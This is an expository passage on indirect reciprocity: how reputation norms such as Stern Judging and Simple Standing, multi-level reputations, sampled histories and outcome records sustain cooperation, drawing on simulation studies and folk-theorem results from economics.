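When donors had only the 16 third-order action rules, both Simple Standing and Stern Judging supported high cooperation. With 256 action rules, only Stern Judging did. The assessment rules were the same in both cases, but with the larger set they had to maintain cooperation against many more alternative action rules.

Under Simple Standing, donors stay in good standing whatever they do to a bad recipient, so every action rule that prescribes helping all good recipients protects a donor's reputation equally well. Of the 16 action rules, 4 prescribe this help, and of the 256, 16 do. In each set, only the discriminating rule also prescribes refusing all bad recipients. Under Stern Judging, only the discriminating rule always earns a good reputation.

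A rough calculation shows how weakly Simple Standing protects the discriminating rule. In a population of discriminators, these error rates leave about 3 per cent of people bad at any time. An unconditional helper loses c whenever it helps one of them. But discriminators occasionally misread a good recipient as bad, refuse to help and lose their own good reputation. Unconditional helpers never lose their reputation this way. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, an unconditional helper's payoff is about 0.01 higher than a discriminator's. Under Stern Judging, helping a bad recipient also gives the helper a bad reputation, and the unconditional helper's payoff is about 0.20 lower.

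The discriminating rule can thus disappear by chance under Simple Standing, after which defectors can spread. One random switch in 16 brings it back when there are 16 action rules, but only one in 256 does when there are 256. This difference is probably a large part of why Simple Standing fails in the larger set.

### People who stay good and people who stay bad

Santos and colleagues looked for a pattern among the most cooperative fourth-order rules. It concerns recipients whose current and previous reputations are the same, whom they call enduring good or enduring bad:

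- A donor who helps an enduring good recipient becomes good, and a donor who refuses one becomes bad.
- A good donor who refuses an enduring bad recipient stays good, and a good donor who helps one becomes bad.

The first line applies to both good and bad donors, so the pattern fixes six of the 16 verdicts. The ten it leaves open include all eight about recipients whose reputation has just changed. These are the only recipients about whom an earlier reputation gives observers new information.

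The reason is that enduring bad recipients are probably defectors, while most newly bad recipients became bad through a mistake. In a population of discriminators under Stern Judging, a defector's last two judgements are both bad almost nine times out of ten. For a discriminator, who becomes bad only through mistakes, this happens less than twice in a thousand, so even a lone defector among 50 people is the most likely explanation for an enduring bad reputation. Cooperation depends on denying help to defectors, and much less on how observers judge help given to people who became bad by mistake.

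Fernando Santos's thesis, *Dynamics of Reputation and the Self-organization of Cooperation*, describes the pattern as a necessary condition for a norm to promote cooperation. The pattern is not sufficient, however. It leaves ten verdicts free, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules fit it, but only about 131 rules of any kind exceeded 90 per cent, so at least about seven in eight of the rules that fit must have fallen short.

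The pattern is much more restrictive for third-order norms. If observers ignore the recipient's past, the six fixed verdicts cover every context except (B,B). The two verdicts in (B,B) can be set in four ways, which give L2, L5, L6 and L8. These were the four most cooperative of the leading eight in the simulations with 256 action rules. Among second-order norms, only Stern Judging fits the pattern. No first-order norm fits, because helping would have to be good in one case and bad in another.

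Under all four of these third-order norms, a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. This judgement spreads disagreement when assessment is private, and these four norms were also the least cooperative of the eight in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model. So a pattern that identifies the best norms when reputations are public identifies the worst when they are private.

It is less clear whether a norm has to fit the pattern to work at all. In their 2021 review, Santos and colleagues again let people use all 256 action rules, and they count Standing (L1) among the norms with high cooperation. L1 doesn't fit the pattern, because helping is always good under it. The pattern may only separate the very best norms from other norms that work.

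### Counting conditions

Norms of the same order can differ in complexity. Santos and colleagues measured this by writing each assessment rule as a logical formula for when a donor becomes good. The formula joins alternatives with "or", and each alternative consists of one or more conditions joined with "and". A rule's complexity is the number of conditions, or literals, in the shortest such formula.

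Image scoring has a complexity of 1 because its formula is "the donor helped". Simple Standing has a complexity of 2, with the formula "the donor helped, or the recipient is bad". The 2021 review gives it a complexity of 3, based on the formula "the donor helped, or the donor refused and the recipient is bad", but "the donor refused" is redundant there. Stern Judging has a complexity of 4, with the formula "the donor helped and the recipient is good, or the donor refused and the recipient is bad".

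The same method gives the following values for the leading eight.

| Norm | A donor becomes or stays good if they | Literals | Fits the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | helped, or are good and met a bad recipient | 3 | no |
| L2 | helped a good recipient, or are bad and helped, or are good and refused a bad recipient | 7 | yes |
| Simple Standing (L3) | helped, or met a bad recipient | 2 | no |
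| L4 | helped a good recipient, or refused a bad one, or are good and met a bad one | 6 | no |
| L5 | helped a good recipient, or refused a bad one, or are bad and helped | 6 | yes |
| Stern Judging (L6) | helped a good recipient, or refused a bad one | 4 | yes |
| Staying (L7) | helped a good recipient, or are good and met a bad one | 4 | no |
| L8 | helped a good recipient, or are good and refused a bad one | 5 | yes |

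Fourth-order rules can need as many as 32 literals. *The simple logic of cooperation* gives an example of a rule that people would struggle to understand. Donors are judged good if they help someone who has stayed good, if they are already good and help someone who has only just become good, or if they are bad and refuse to help someone who has stayed bad. The shortest formula for this rule has ten literals.

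The measure comes from research on how people learn categories. The 2021 review calls it a relatively good guide to how easily people learn a logical concept, though with known limitations.

Stern Judging, which has four literals, brought cooperation above 90 per cent, and no more complicated rule did better. At each level of complexity above four, the most cooperative rule was fourth-order. This is weaker support for memory than it seems, because every rule that needs more than 12 literals is fourth-order. Among rules with at most five literals, the fourth-order ones generally did worse than the simpler ones.

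### Charging donors for complexity

Complicated behaviour may also take effort, so Santos and colleagues ran simulations that deducted 0.1, a tenth of the cost of helping, from a person's payoff for each literal in their action rule. People who always help or always defect have no deduction, since they ignore reputations. The deduction is 0.1 for discriminators, whose rule has one literal, "the recipient is good", and 0.2 for donors who help only people who are good now and were good before.

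With the charge, Stern Judging still supported as much cooperation as any other norm. The charge reduced cooperation most under the more elaborate fourth-order norms, which no longer promoted it. Even without a charge, people under Stern Judging mostly used simple action rules. The discriminating rule is the best response to that norm, and remembering anything more would not benefit them.

The complexity penalty applies only to donors. Observers can apply a rule with 32 literals without penalty, although in a real community they would have to remember and interpret the same history. If observers were penalized too, fourth-order norms would presumably look even worse, but Stern Judging would also do worse relative to Simple Standing and image scoring, which are simpler to apply.

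In their 2021 review, Santos and colleagues varied the complexity cost per literal from about 0.01 upward under four norms. Cooperation was high under Stern Judging, L1 and L8 when this cost was close to zero, but the ranking of the norms changed as it rose. The best norm therefore depends partly on how hard people find it to follow a complicated action rule.

Santos and colleagues cite a parallel in online trade, where the economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas found that publishing a seller's detailed feedback history improves cooperation no more than publishing only the latest rating. They add that their own model would need changes before it could apply to online trading platforms.

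### Could more history still help?

Remembering earlier reputations could raise cooperation only slightly in the simulations. When each kind of mistake occurs at a rate of 1 per cent and everyone follows the discriminating rule under Stern Judging, donors help in about 94 per cent of encounters. If everyone always tried to help, the figure would be 99 per cent, so even the best possible norm could add only five percentage points. At error rates of 5 per cent, the same calculation gives 76 and 95 per cent, so a norm that let observers tell a single mistake from a habit could add much more, up to 19 points.

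Santos and colleagues varied the population size, the benefit, the rate at which people misread reputations and how often acts led to a new reputation. They report these checks for a dozen norms, only two of which use an earlier reputation. One is the combination of Simple Standing and Stern Judging described above, and the other applies the two norms the other way round. The checks support the finding that Stern Judging is robust, but provide little evidence about whether other fourth-order norms would overtake it under harsher conditions.

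Averages over simulations may also hide differences between individual runs. When a norm uses one earlier reputation, there are four kinds of people instead of two, because someone who is good now may have been good or bad before. The equation for the share of good people is then not enough, and it is harder to prove that reputations always settle at the same level. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) proves this for five simple norms, including Stern Judging, but leaves higher-order norms as an open problem. It mentions unpublished work in which reputations under third-order norms could settle at either of two levels. This can't happen in Glynatsi and colleagues' model, which has public assessment and assessment errors, so whether it happens evidently depends on how people form their opinions.

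A later search by Peña and colleagues also examined 65,536 assessment rules, but its fourth input was the co-player's action in the same encounter rather than an earlier reputation. Of the leading eight, only L2, L5, L6 and L8 resisted unconditional cooperators in every game they studied. So the judgement that helping a bad person is wrong again separated the more robust norms from the rest.

The fourth input was again unnecessary. When mistakes are very rare, 256 of the norms that Peña and colleagues tested produce nearly full cooperation and are stable in every game. The simplest is L2, under which observers ignore the co-player's action.

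Stern Judging narrowly fails to qualify for this group because of snowdrift games, in which the best response to a defector is to cooperate. Stern Judging requires two bad players to defect against each other. A player who cooperates instead stays bad for one more round, but in about a third of the range of snowdrift payoffs can still earn more over the two rounds than one who follows the norm. L2 prescribes cooperation between two bad players, so the player's own current reputation is useful here, even though the earlier reputation isn't.

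Both searches assume that reputations are public. People in the 2018 simulations sometimes misread a reputation, but the label is shared, so the next person to look it up would usually get it right. Such mistakes don't accumulate as they do when people hold private opinions.

Using an earlier reputation might help most when people hold private opinions. Under Stern Judging, if Dave mistakenly considers Bob bad, he also considers Alice bad when she helps Bob. Under the combined norm, he remembers that Bob was good until recently, applies Simple Standing and still approves of Alice. His mistake would spread only if he misjudged Bob twice in a row. Someone who regularly helped defectors would still lose their good reputation, as under Stern Judging. This reasoning considers only a single mistake, and it would take simulations with private opinions to find out whether the advantage remains when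 everyone makes mistakes.

One step is also a very short memory. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) models observers who remember several acts and tolerate a limited number of bad ones. Of the norms tested, Stern Judging then becomes the least favourable to cooperation, which requires a very large benefit and tolerant observers.

The kind of information people remember may matter more than how far back it goes. In *A House Divided*, Wild, Spiess and colleagues propose a system called Gandhi, which records what each person did the last time they met someone good and the last time they met someone bad. A person is good only if they helped the good one and refused to help the bad one.

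A defector who refuses to help another bad person becomes good under Stern Judging but stays bad under Gandhi, because their record still includes a refusal to help someone good. An unconditional helper also stays bad under Gandhi after helping someone good, because of the last time they helped someone bad.

Wild and colleagues tested the system on a grid where people interact with their eight neighbours and everyone agrees on reputations. To calculate how fast its followers advance into an area full of defectors, they used a simplified model in which people stand in a line. They compared Gandhi with an ideal strategy whose followers recognise each other by a secret mark, and so never help an outsider by mistake. Gandhi's followers used only public information and advanced about eight-ninths as fast. They were slightly slower because a newly converted defector sometimes needs an extra round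 to earn a good reputation.

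## Reputations with several levels and judgements from several past acts

A community can also keep part of a person's history without remembering individual acts. Suppose reputations have three levels, good (G), neutral (N) and bad (B), and each verdict moves the donor up or down by one level. A bad verdict then moves a good donor to N rather than B, so earlier good acts still affect the donor's reputation.

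In the following example, Bob and Dave each have five turns as donor and meet only good recipients. Bob helps four times and fails to help once by mistake, while Dave refuses four times and helps once.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's act | | helps | helps | refuses | helps | helps |
| Bob, two levels | G | G | G | B | G | G |
| Bob, three levels | G | G | G | N | G | G |
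| Dave's act | | refuses | refuses | helps | refuses | refuses |
| Dave, two levels | G | B | B | G | B | B |
| Dave, three levels | G | N | B | N | B | B |

After the third turn, the two-level reputation puts Dave above Bob, although Bob has been far more helpful. With three levels, both are neutral (N). Donors who refuse only bad people would help Bob after every turn and Dave after two of the five. The score is still a crude summary, since N doesn't show that Bob has helped more than Dave.

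If a donor's new reputation level depends on the old one, the norm is, strictly speaking, third-order, even if observers ignore the donor's reputation when they judge the act.

### Image scoring with three levels

The experiment in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* suggests that people change their opinions gradually. Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda (2013), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations*, analysed public reputations with three levels. Observers judge an act from the action and the recipient's level, which gives six cases and 2⁶ = 64 norms. Donors consider only the recipient's level, so there are eight action rules.

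With implementation and assessment errors both at 2 per cent, Tanabe and colleagues found 12 combinations of norm and action rule that were stable and cooperative, plus five in which two action rules coexist. In all of them, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. The outcome then depends mainly on how observers judge dealings with neutral people:

- If refusing a neutral recipient is good, donors help only good people. They help in about 94 per cent of encounters, and b has to exceed c by only 0.4 per cent. These norms are close to Simple Standing and Stern Judging, with N as a milder kind of bad.
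- If any dealing with a neutral recipient is bad, as under Shunning, donors help in only 66 per cent of encounters. But unlike under two-level Shunning, cooperation becomes complete as errors become rare, provided that refusing a bad recipient is good.
- If helping a neutral recipient is good and refusing one is bad, most donors help both good and neutral people. This group includes image scoring.

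Murase and Hilbe showed that with two public reputation levels, no first-order norm can be strictly stable, because the lower and upper limits on b/c coincide. Adding a third level separates these limits. Let Φ be the chance that a person's next act earns a good verdict. In the long run, the person is at G, N and B in the proportions Φ² : Φ(1 − Φ) : (1 − Φ)². The next table gives the share of time that donors who refuse only bad people would help this person.

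| Chance of a good verdict, Φ | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (never helps) | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 96% (nearly always tries to help) | 96% | 99.8% |

With two reputation levels, every additional act of help brings the same return, so a donor should help everyone or nobody. With three levels the return diminishes, and the best rate of helping can lie between these extremes. Under image scoring with 2 per cent errors, a population consisting entirely of donors who refuse only bad people is stable if b/c is between 8.2 and 12.5. At higher ratios these donors coexist with unconditional helpers, and at lower ratios, down to 1.9, they coexist with stricter donors who also refuse neutral people. Cooperation exceeds 94 per cent in all three ranges.

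As errors become rare, only the mixture of generous and strict donors survives. Suppose a good donor meets a neutral recipient. A strict donor refuses and becomes neutral. Until their next turn as donor, they receive help only from generous people, who make up a share q of the population, so their expected payoff is qb. A generous donor loses c by helping, stays good and receives b. The two do equally well when qb = b − c, so q = 1 − c/b.

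Donors who know their own score can also exploit the spare level. A strategy called Self refuses to help when its own reputation is good and helps otherwise. Its reputation alternates between G and N, so generous donors always help it, though it helps only half the time. Self invades every population that Tanabe and colleagues found in the third group. It fails if a bad verdict moves a good donor straight to B half the time, because a selfish refusal is then risky.

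### A search through 33 billion norms

In that model, N lies between G and B by assumption. Murase, Kim and Baek (2021), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, dropped this assumption and treated the three reputations as mere labels. A third-order assessment rule then assigns one of three labels in each of 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases, so there are 3¹⁸ (about 387 million) such rules. Removing duplicates that differ only in their labels leaves 64,573,605. Each can be paired with any of 2⁹ = 512 action rules, which gives 33,061,685,760 norms.

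Murase and colleagues checked them all on a supercomputer, with public assessment and error rates of 0.1 per cent. They kept a norm if donors cooperated in at least 99 per cent of encounters and every other action rule earned less. The same 2,067,861 norms, about one in 16,000, passed at every b/c they tested between 1.1 and 10. They then named the most common label G, used B for the label that a good donor receives for refusing a good recipient, and named the remaining label N.

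They summarise the successful norms in four rules, and conjecture that these hold for more elaborate reputations too:

1. The majority of the population, but not necessarily everyone, maintains cooperation.
2. Observers identify defectors.
3. People punish defectors by refusing to help them, and the norm justifies this fully or partially.
4. Defectors apologise, and the community forgives them at once or gradually.

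The leading eight satisfy the strictest version of each rule, with full justification and immediate forgiveness. They appear among the three-label norms either when N plays no part or when G and N have the same function and merge into a single label. In some norms of the second kind, a donor who helps alternates between G and N, so half the population has each label and both halves help each other.

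Under a norm with only partial justification, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient can drop to neutral (N), and the next good donor then refuses the first. Murase and colleagues call this "unfair" punishment, since the first donor did what the norm required. It would destroy cooperation with two labels, but here the damage stops after one step because a good donor who refuses a neutral person stays good.

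A less intuitive three-label norm requires people to apologise by defecting. A bad donor must first help a good recipient to become neutral, and then refuse to help a good recipient to become good again. A neutral donor who helps a good recipient stays neutral. Under the secondary sixteen, an offender saves c twice and loses b only once, so the condition is b > 2c. The third label adds a second period of exclusion, because good donors refuse both bad and neutral people. An offender therefore still saves c twice but now loses b twice, and b > c is enough. Mistakes do more harm under this norm, however. At the error rates above, donors withhold help in about 0.55 per cent of encounters, compared with 0.2 per cent under a norm that works like the leading eight.

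Only 33 of the two million norms are second-order, and 21 of those reduce to Simple Standing or Stern Judging when two labels merge. The small number of second-order norms is weak evidence about their quality, because third-order norms vastly outnumber them to begin with.

### Private scores with a threshold

Both of these models assume public reputations. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) tested finer reputations with private opinions and frequent mistakes, the conditions that make agreement hardest. Each observer keeps a score for everyone, from −R to R. Scores of zero or more count as good and negative scores as bad. The observer uses these two labels to apply one of the leading eight norms, then raises or lowers the donor's score by one.

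If Dave has given Bob a score of 4 and misperceives one act, the score falls to 3. Dave still considers Bob good, so he also judges Alice correctly when she helps Bob. With two levels, the same mistake would have made Bob bad in Dave's eyes and, under Stern Judging, Alice too. Schmid and colleagues showed that after a single disagreement, scores restore agreement faster and with higher probability than two-level reputations under all eight norms. In large populations, agreement usually returned before anyone refused to help. Populations that followed a single norm approached full cooperation as the number of levels grew, even under Stern Judging, where the cooperation rate is only one half with two levels.

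This did not make all eight norms successful in evolution. Schmid and colleagues let each norm compete with unconditional helpers and defectors in a population of 50, using scores from −5 to 5, b = 5c and a 5 per cent chance of misperceiving an act. When the competing norm was L1, L2 or L7, the population followed it more than 80 per cent of the time. The figure was almost 70 per cent for L8, but L3 to L6 hardly evolved. When the chance of misperception was 10 per cent, cooperation under L1, L2 and L7 was still above 80 per cent.

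L3 to L6 fail for the same reason as they do with two levels. Defectors earn good verdicts by refusing one another, so about half of them look good. With eleven levels, half of their refusals earn a point and half lose one, so their scores drift without settling. A finer score averages out random mistakes, but that doesn't help here because the verdicts carry no information about who is a defector. Under the other four norms, a defector whose score has become negative can gain points only through misperceptions.

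Schmid and colleagues therefore add to Ohtsuki and Iwasa's requirements that a norm must not be "gullible", meaning it must never reward a bad person for refusing to help another bad person. No second-order norm that accepts justified defection can meet this requirement, because its observers cannot tell a bad donor's refusal from a good donor's.

L1, L2, L7 and L8 did best with an intermediate number of levels, because with too many, a defector with a high score can collect help for a long time before the score turns negative. The population followed L2 for 89 per cent of the time with two levels but only 46 per cent with three. Under L7 and L8, if everyone starts with a negative score, nobody can find a good person to help, and all scores stay negative.

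The high success rates may partly reflect the short list of competitors, as Schmid and colleagues did not test scores in a competition among all 2,080 norms. The scores helped mainly by letting L1, L2, L7 and L8 displace defectors. Unconditional helpers and followers of each norm could still replace one another by chance.

### Judging from several observed acts

An observer can look at several past acts at once instead of updating a score. In 2011 the economist Ulrich Berger proposed tolerant scoring, under which donors refuse only people who defected in both of their last two rounds. *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information* (Berger and Grüne, 2016) generalised this to donors who see a random sample of n past acts and help if at most i of them were refusals. These donors know nothing about the recipients of those acts, as with the economists'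 records that count a person's defections.

For n = 2 and i = 1, someone who helps at rate p receives help with probability

f(p) = (1 − μₑ)[1 − (1 − p)²].

When everyone follows this rule, the rate of helping settles where f(p) = p, which gives p = 2 − 1/(1 − μₑ). If one attempt in twenty fails, p is about 0.947. A deviant who helps at another rate p′ earns bf(p′) − cp′. Because f is curved, this payoff peaks where the slope of f equals c/b. The rule is therefore stable if c/b is close to the slope at p, which is 2μₑ, or 0.1. The match need not be exact, because only a few other thresholds are possible. By Berger and Grüne's formulas, the rule resists all of them if b/c is between about 5.3 and 10.3.

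They proved that such a range exists for any n of at least 2 and any tolerance from 1 to n − 1, provided errors are rare enough for followers to keep cooperating with each other. For many other values of b/c, a mixture of two neighbouring tolerance levels is stable. With n = 1, f is a straight line below p, and cooperation dies out. The result requires errors, because without them f would be flat at full cooperation and a donor could occasionally refuse at almost no risk.

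A person's payoff depends only on how often they help, so someone who helps every recipient with probability p earns as much as a follower and can spread by chance. This limits Berger and Grüne's result, which holds for threshold rules and, with rare exceptions, other fixed responses to the sample, but not for random helpers.

Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, extended the approach to second-order norms and private opinions. Each observer independently samples M acts of a person, judges each act by the norm, and considers the person good if at least a fraction q of them were good. The simplest tolerant version, with M = 2 and q = ½, is called "look twice, forgive once".

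Looking twice and forgiving once stops disagreement from growing under Stern Judging. Suppose each person independently considers 10 per cent of the others bad, and nobody makes new mistakes. A donor and an observer then disagree about a recipient 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time, and the observer disapproves of the donor's act whenever they disagree. If observers judge from one act, the share of bad opinions therefore rises from 10 to 18 per cent. If they look twice and forgive once, they must see two such acts to form a bad opinion, which happens only about 3 per cent of the time, so the share falls.

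With b = 5c and both error rates at 2 per cent, the rule resisted unconditional helpers and defectors under image scoring, Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning. Under each of these norms, people considered more than 99.8 per cent of others good. Strict observers, who require both acts to be good, did worse than observers who look only once, because a second look gives them another chance to see an isolated bad act.

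Observing two acts instead of one doesn't help the rule spread among defectors. Under Stern Judging, if a share g of defectors look good, a refusal looks bad with probability g. An observer considers a defector bad only after seeing two bad refusals, so g = 1 − g², which gives g ≈ 0.62. With a single observation the share is one half, so this forgiveness makes more defectors look good.

Under image scoring, the stable population contains a tolerant majority and a few strict observers. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that this mixture withstood random helpers at every helping rate they tried, in steps of ten percentage points. That result is probably an artefact of the step size. In the mixture, strict observers try to help about 92 per cent of the time and tolerant ones almost always, and both earn the same. Because the payoff curve is concave, a random helper with a rate between these two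 should earn slightly more than either.

When M could vary from 2 to 10 with q fixed, populations usually settled on the smallest available number, even though getting more information did not directly reduce people's payoffs. Well-informed observers recognise more reliably that others are mostly helpful, so they keep helping less informed people who occasionally refuse to help them. Larger samples became common only when errors were very frequent or the benefit was very high.

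### Extra levels compared with the donor's own reputation

Under public assessment, adding a third reputation level can have similar effects to using a third-order norm such as Staying, because both make a good reputation last longer. The table compares them when one verdict in ten is wrong and no other errors occur. In the three-level version of Stern Judging, donors help only people at G, and observers treat everyone else as bad when they judge an act.

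| With μ = 0.1 | Stern Judging, two levels | Staying, two levels | Stern Judging, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with help | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Minimum b/c for a good donor to help | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Minimum b/c for a bad donor to help | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.26 |

With three levels, a good person who drops to N loses help and may drop further, so the step between G and N is worth about 1.10b. The step from B to N is worth only 0.99b, since a neutral person still receives no help until they are judged good once more. Good donors therefore have a stronger incentive to help than under two-level Stern Judging, but bad donors have a slightly weaker one and stop helping first. Staying strengthens both incentives, because a single act of help towards a good person still fully restores a bad donor's reputation. Donors in Tanabe and colleagues' model cannot take their own level into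 account, so the model's very low thresholds don't reflect bad donors' weaker incentive.

Under private assessment, extra levels or extra observations keep one mistake from turning into a chain of disagreements. Considering the donor's own reputation does not reliably prevent this, since L8 does so and still collapses with two levels. But it lets observers deny credit to defectors who refuse to help one another, which adding levels to Simple Standing or Stern Judging cannot do. In the simulations of Schmid and colleagues, Stern Judging with eleven levels worked well once everyone followed it but almost never replaced defection, whereas L1 and L7 with eleven levels worked well and also replaced defection.

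## Records that include how partners behaved

All the norms described so far that excuse a justified defection require observers to know the recipient's reputation. Economists have found another way to recognise such defections, using models in which each player carries a record that the current partner can see. In 2021 Clark and colleagues showed that this record only has to list what its holder and the holder's partner did in each encounter, with no information about that partner's past.

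### Records, lifetimes and the steady state

In these models both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The closest equivalent to the donation game is an exchange of gifts, in which each player can give up c to give the other b. Two cooperators each earn b − c and two defectors earn nothing. If only one cooperates, the defector earns b and the cooperator loses c.

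The population is infinitely large, and everyone meets a new random partner each round. A player survives to the next round with probability γ, so lifetimes average 1/(1 − γ) rounds, and newcomers with blank records replace those who leave. Before choosing, players see only their own record and their partner's.

Updates to an outcome record can use both players' actions but not the partner's record, which updates to an interdependent record can use. Updates to an own-action record cannot use the partner's action either, and for many payoffs this kind of record cannot sustain cooperation.

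In a steady state, the share of players with each record stays constant, although individual records keep changing. These shares affect what each player gains by cooperating, and the players' choices determine the shares. Clark and colleagues proved that every outcome record has a steady state, whatever strategy players follow, but that some interdependent records have none. Suppose, for example, that each player's record is a number, and after every meeting both players' numbers become one more than the larger of the two. If players live for more than two rounds on average, the numbers keep rising and the shares never settle.

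The main results concern the limit in which players live very long and recording errors are very rare. Cooperation is easiest to sustain there, because short-lived players have little future payoff to lose and very noisy records carry little information.

### Earlier models with labels

Rosenthal (1979), in *Sequences of Games with Varying Opponents*, studied players who keep changing opponents and whose beliefs about the next opponent must be correct on average. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, I*, describe the special case in which players see only their opponent's latest action. Robert Sugden's 1986 model of good standing added the context of that action.

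Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that a community can sustain cooperation even if people know only their own experience. People who have been cheated start to defect against everyone, so defection spreads, and the fear of starting this deters people from defecting first. The threat does not work in very large populations because the defections take too long to reach the person who started them.

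Kandori also proved that patient players can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if everyone carries a label that changes in a systematic way. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Hasker (2007), in *Social norms and choice*, writes out Kandori's strategy for the prisoner's dilemma. Every player, whatever their own label, must cooperate with players labeled 0 and defect against everyone else. Players who break this rule get the label 2, which falls by one in each round that they obey. This is Stern Judging with a punishment of two rounds instead of one.

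The strategy relies on random matching. Offenders who are making amends cooperate while their partner defects, so other players want to be matched with them. Hasker gives an example in which players can choose their partners and an offender does better by offending again.

In *Social Norms and Random Matching Games*, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1995) proved a folk theorem for very large populations. Each player has a status level, and updates can depend on the partner's status, which makes the records interdependent. The proof relies on permanent punishment, so it assumes there are no errors. With errors, the number of people being punished would keep growing.

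Folk theorems do not show that a community will choose a good outcome. Dal Bó (2007), in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, proves a folk theorem that also covers very unequal outcomes. In one example, ten identical players form three castes. The single member of the top caste always defects and earns 4 per round, the three in the middle earn 3, and the six at the bottom always cooperate and earn 2/3. Those at the bottom keep cooperating because they would be punished for deviating and end up with even less.

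### How a partner's action justifies a defection

Suppose Alice is in good standing and meets Bob, who is in bad standing. Both see this in the records and defect. If Alice instead defects against Carol, who is in good standing, Carol cooperates. Alice's record shows mutual defection in the first case and one-sided defection in the second, so later partners can tell the justified defection from the unjustified one without knowing anything else about Bob or Carol.

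Clark and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem for outcome records (Theorem 2). A player's minmax payoff is the most they can earn when their partner chooses the action that hurts them most. If an action gives both players more than this when both choose it, then in the limit of long lives and rare errors there is a strict equilibrium in which almost everyone takes that action. In the gift exchange, the minmax payoff is zero, so cooperation is possible whenever b > c. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite's conclusion therefore holds even with less information and with errors.

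A player in good standing keeps it after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and loses it after any other outcome. Carol loses hers even when Alice cheats her. Her record shows that she cooperated with a defector, as it would if she had failed to punish someone in bad standing. In the exchange of gifts this penalty is unnecessary, because cooperating with a defector already lowers a player's payoff by c and brings no benefit.

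In Kandori's strategy and the leading eight, offenders apologize by cooperating with good people who defect against them. This form of apology does not work with outcome records, because the good person's record would show a defection against a cooperator, just as if they had cheated someone in good standing. Offenders therefore have to defect while they are being punished, and both players lose the gains from cooperation.

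### Punishment for a fixed number of rounds

In one of the two constructions behind the theorem, players in bad standing return to good standing after M rounds of mutual punishment. In the exchange of gifts, both players defect in these rounds. An unjustified defection gains c at once, and each round of punishment costs b − c, so for long-lived players and rare errors the punishment is a sufficient deterrent if

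M(b − c) > c.

One round is enough if b = 5c, but it takes three if b = 1.5c. Suppose that b = 1.5c and that 1 per cent of the encounters of players in good standing are wrongly recorded as offences. Each error leads to about three rounds in bad standing, so about 3 per cent of players are in bad standing at any time, and both players cooperate in about 94 per cent of encounters. As errors become rarer, M can stay the same, so the share of players in bad standing falls to zero.

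Two players who are supposed to punish each other might agree on actions that are better for both. Clark and colleagues call an equilibrium coordination-proof if no pair of players can do this. For any two records, there must be no other pair of actions that both players would prefer to the prescribed ones and from which neither would want to deviate. The comparison includes the effect on their future payoffs.

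The fixed punishment can fail this test in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose players earn 2 each from the action the norm prescribes and 0 each during punishment, but could earn 5 each from a third action that is an equilibrium of the single encounter. Two players in bad standing would both prefer the third action, because it gains them 5 each and delays their return to good standing by only a round, which loses them about 2. In the exchange of gifts, two players in bad standing could gain only by agreeing to cooperate with each other. Neither would keep the agreement, because each would lose c by cooperating and would not return to good standing any sooner. The fixed punishment is therefore coordination-proof in that game.

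### Permanent punishment with interleaved histories

The other construction is coordination-proof in a wider range of games, but the punishment outcome must be a strict equilibrium of the single encounter, and no other such equilibrium can be better for both players. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. Anyone who loses good standing is punished for life. Two players in bad standing therefore cannot affect their future, so they would keep only agreements that are equilibria of the single encounter, and none of these is better for both than the punishment.

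When players live long, however, almost everyone is eventually recorded as an offender by mistake. If players live for 1,000 rounds on average and 1 per cent of outcomes are wrongly recorded as offences, only about 9 per cent of players are in good standing.

Clark and colleagues solve this by dividing each player's history into N interleaved threads. With N = 100, players consider only what happened 100 rounds ago, 200 rounds ago, 300 rounds ago and so on. An error then leads to punishment in only one round out of every 100. Each thread lasts about ten rounds on average, and about 91 per cent of players are in good standing in any given thread. The punishment is still substantial, because a player who deliberately defects loses nearly eight rounds' worth of mutual cooperation over a lifetime.

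With a fixed punishment, a record only has to show whether its holder is in good standing and, if not, how many rounds of punishment remain. Threads require the record to show when each offence happened as well.

### Why neither player may move first

Both constructions fail if one player can act before the other. If Bob, in bad standing, cooperates first, Alice would lose her good standing by defecting, so she cooperates too. Bob can then get the same treatment as someone in good standing, so he has no reason to protect his reputation. Clark and colleagues note that the only strict equilibria left in this case are equilibria of the single encounter. With interdependent records, Alice could still punish Bob, because her record would also depend on his standing. Clark and colleagues still consider simultaneous choice a reasonable model of encounters in which cooperation develops gradually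 and both players commit before seeing everything the other will do.

The theorem also doesn't apply to the donation game. The recipient in that game takes no action, so an outcome record contains nothing more than an own-action record.

### Information compared with third-order norms

Both third-order norms and outcome records take the holder's own past into account. They differ in how they establish the context of an action.

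| | Third-order norm | Outcome record |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to update Alice's reputation | her reputation, her action, her partner's reputation | her record, her action, her partner's action |
| Needed to decide how to treat Alice | both players' reputations | both players' records |
| What Alice carries | one of two labels | M + 1 possible labels with fixed punishment, or a dated history with threads |

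So outcome records need less information about other people but may need more about the holder. They should also limit the spread of disagreement. Suppose Dave mistakenly considers Bob bad and sees Alice and Bob cooperate. Under Stern Judging he would consider Alice bad too, but if he judged her by the outcome, he would still consider her good. Clark and colleagues do not test this, because in their model everyone who sees a record sees the same one.

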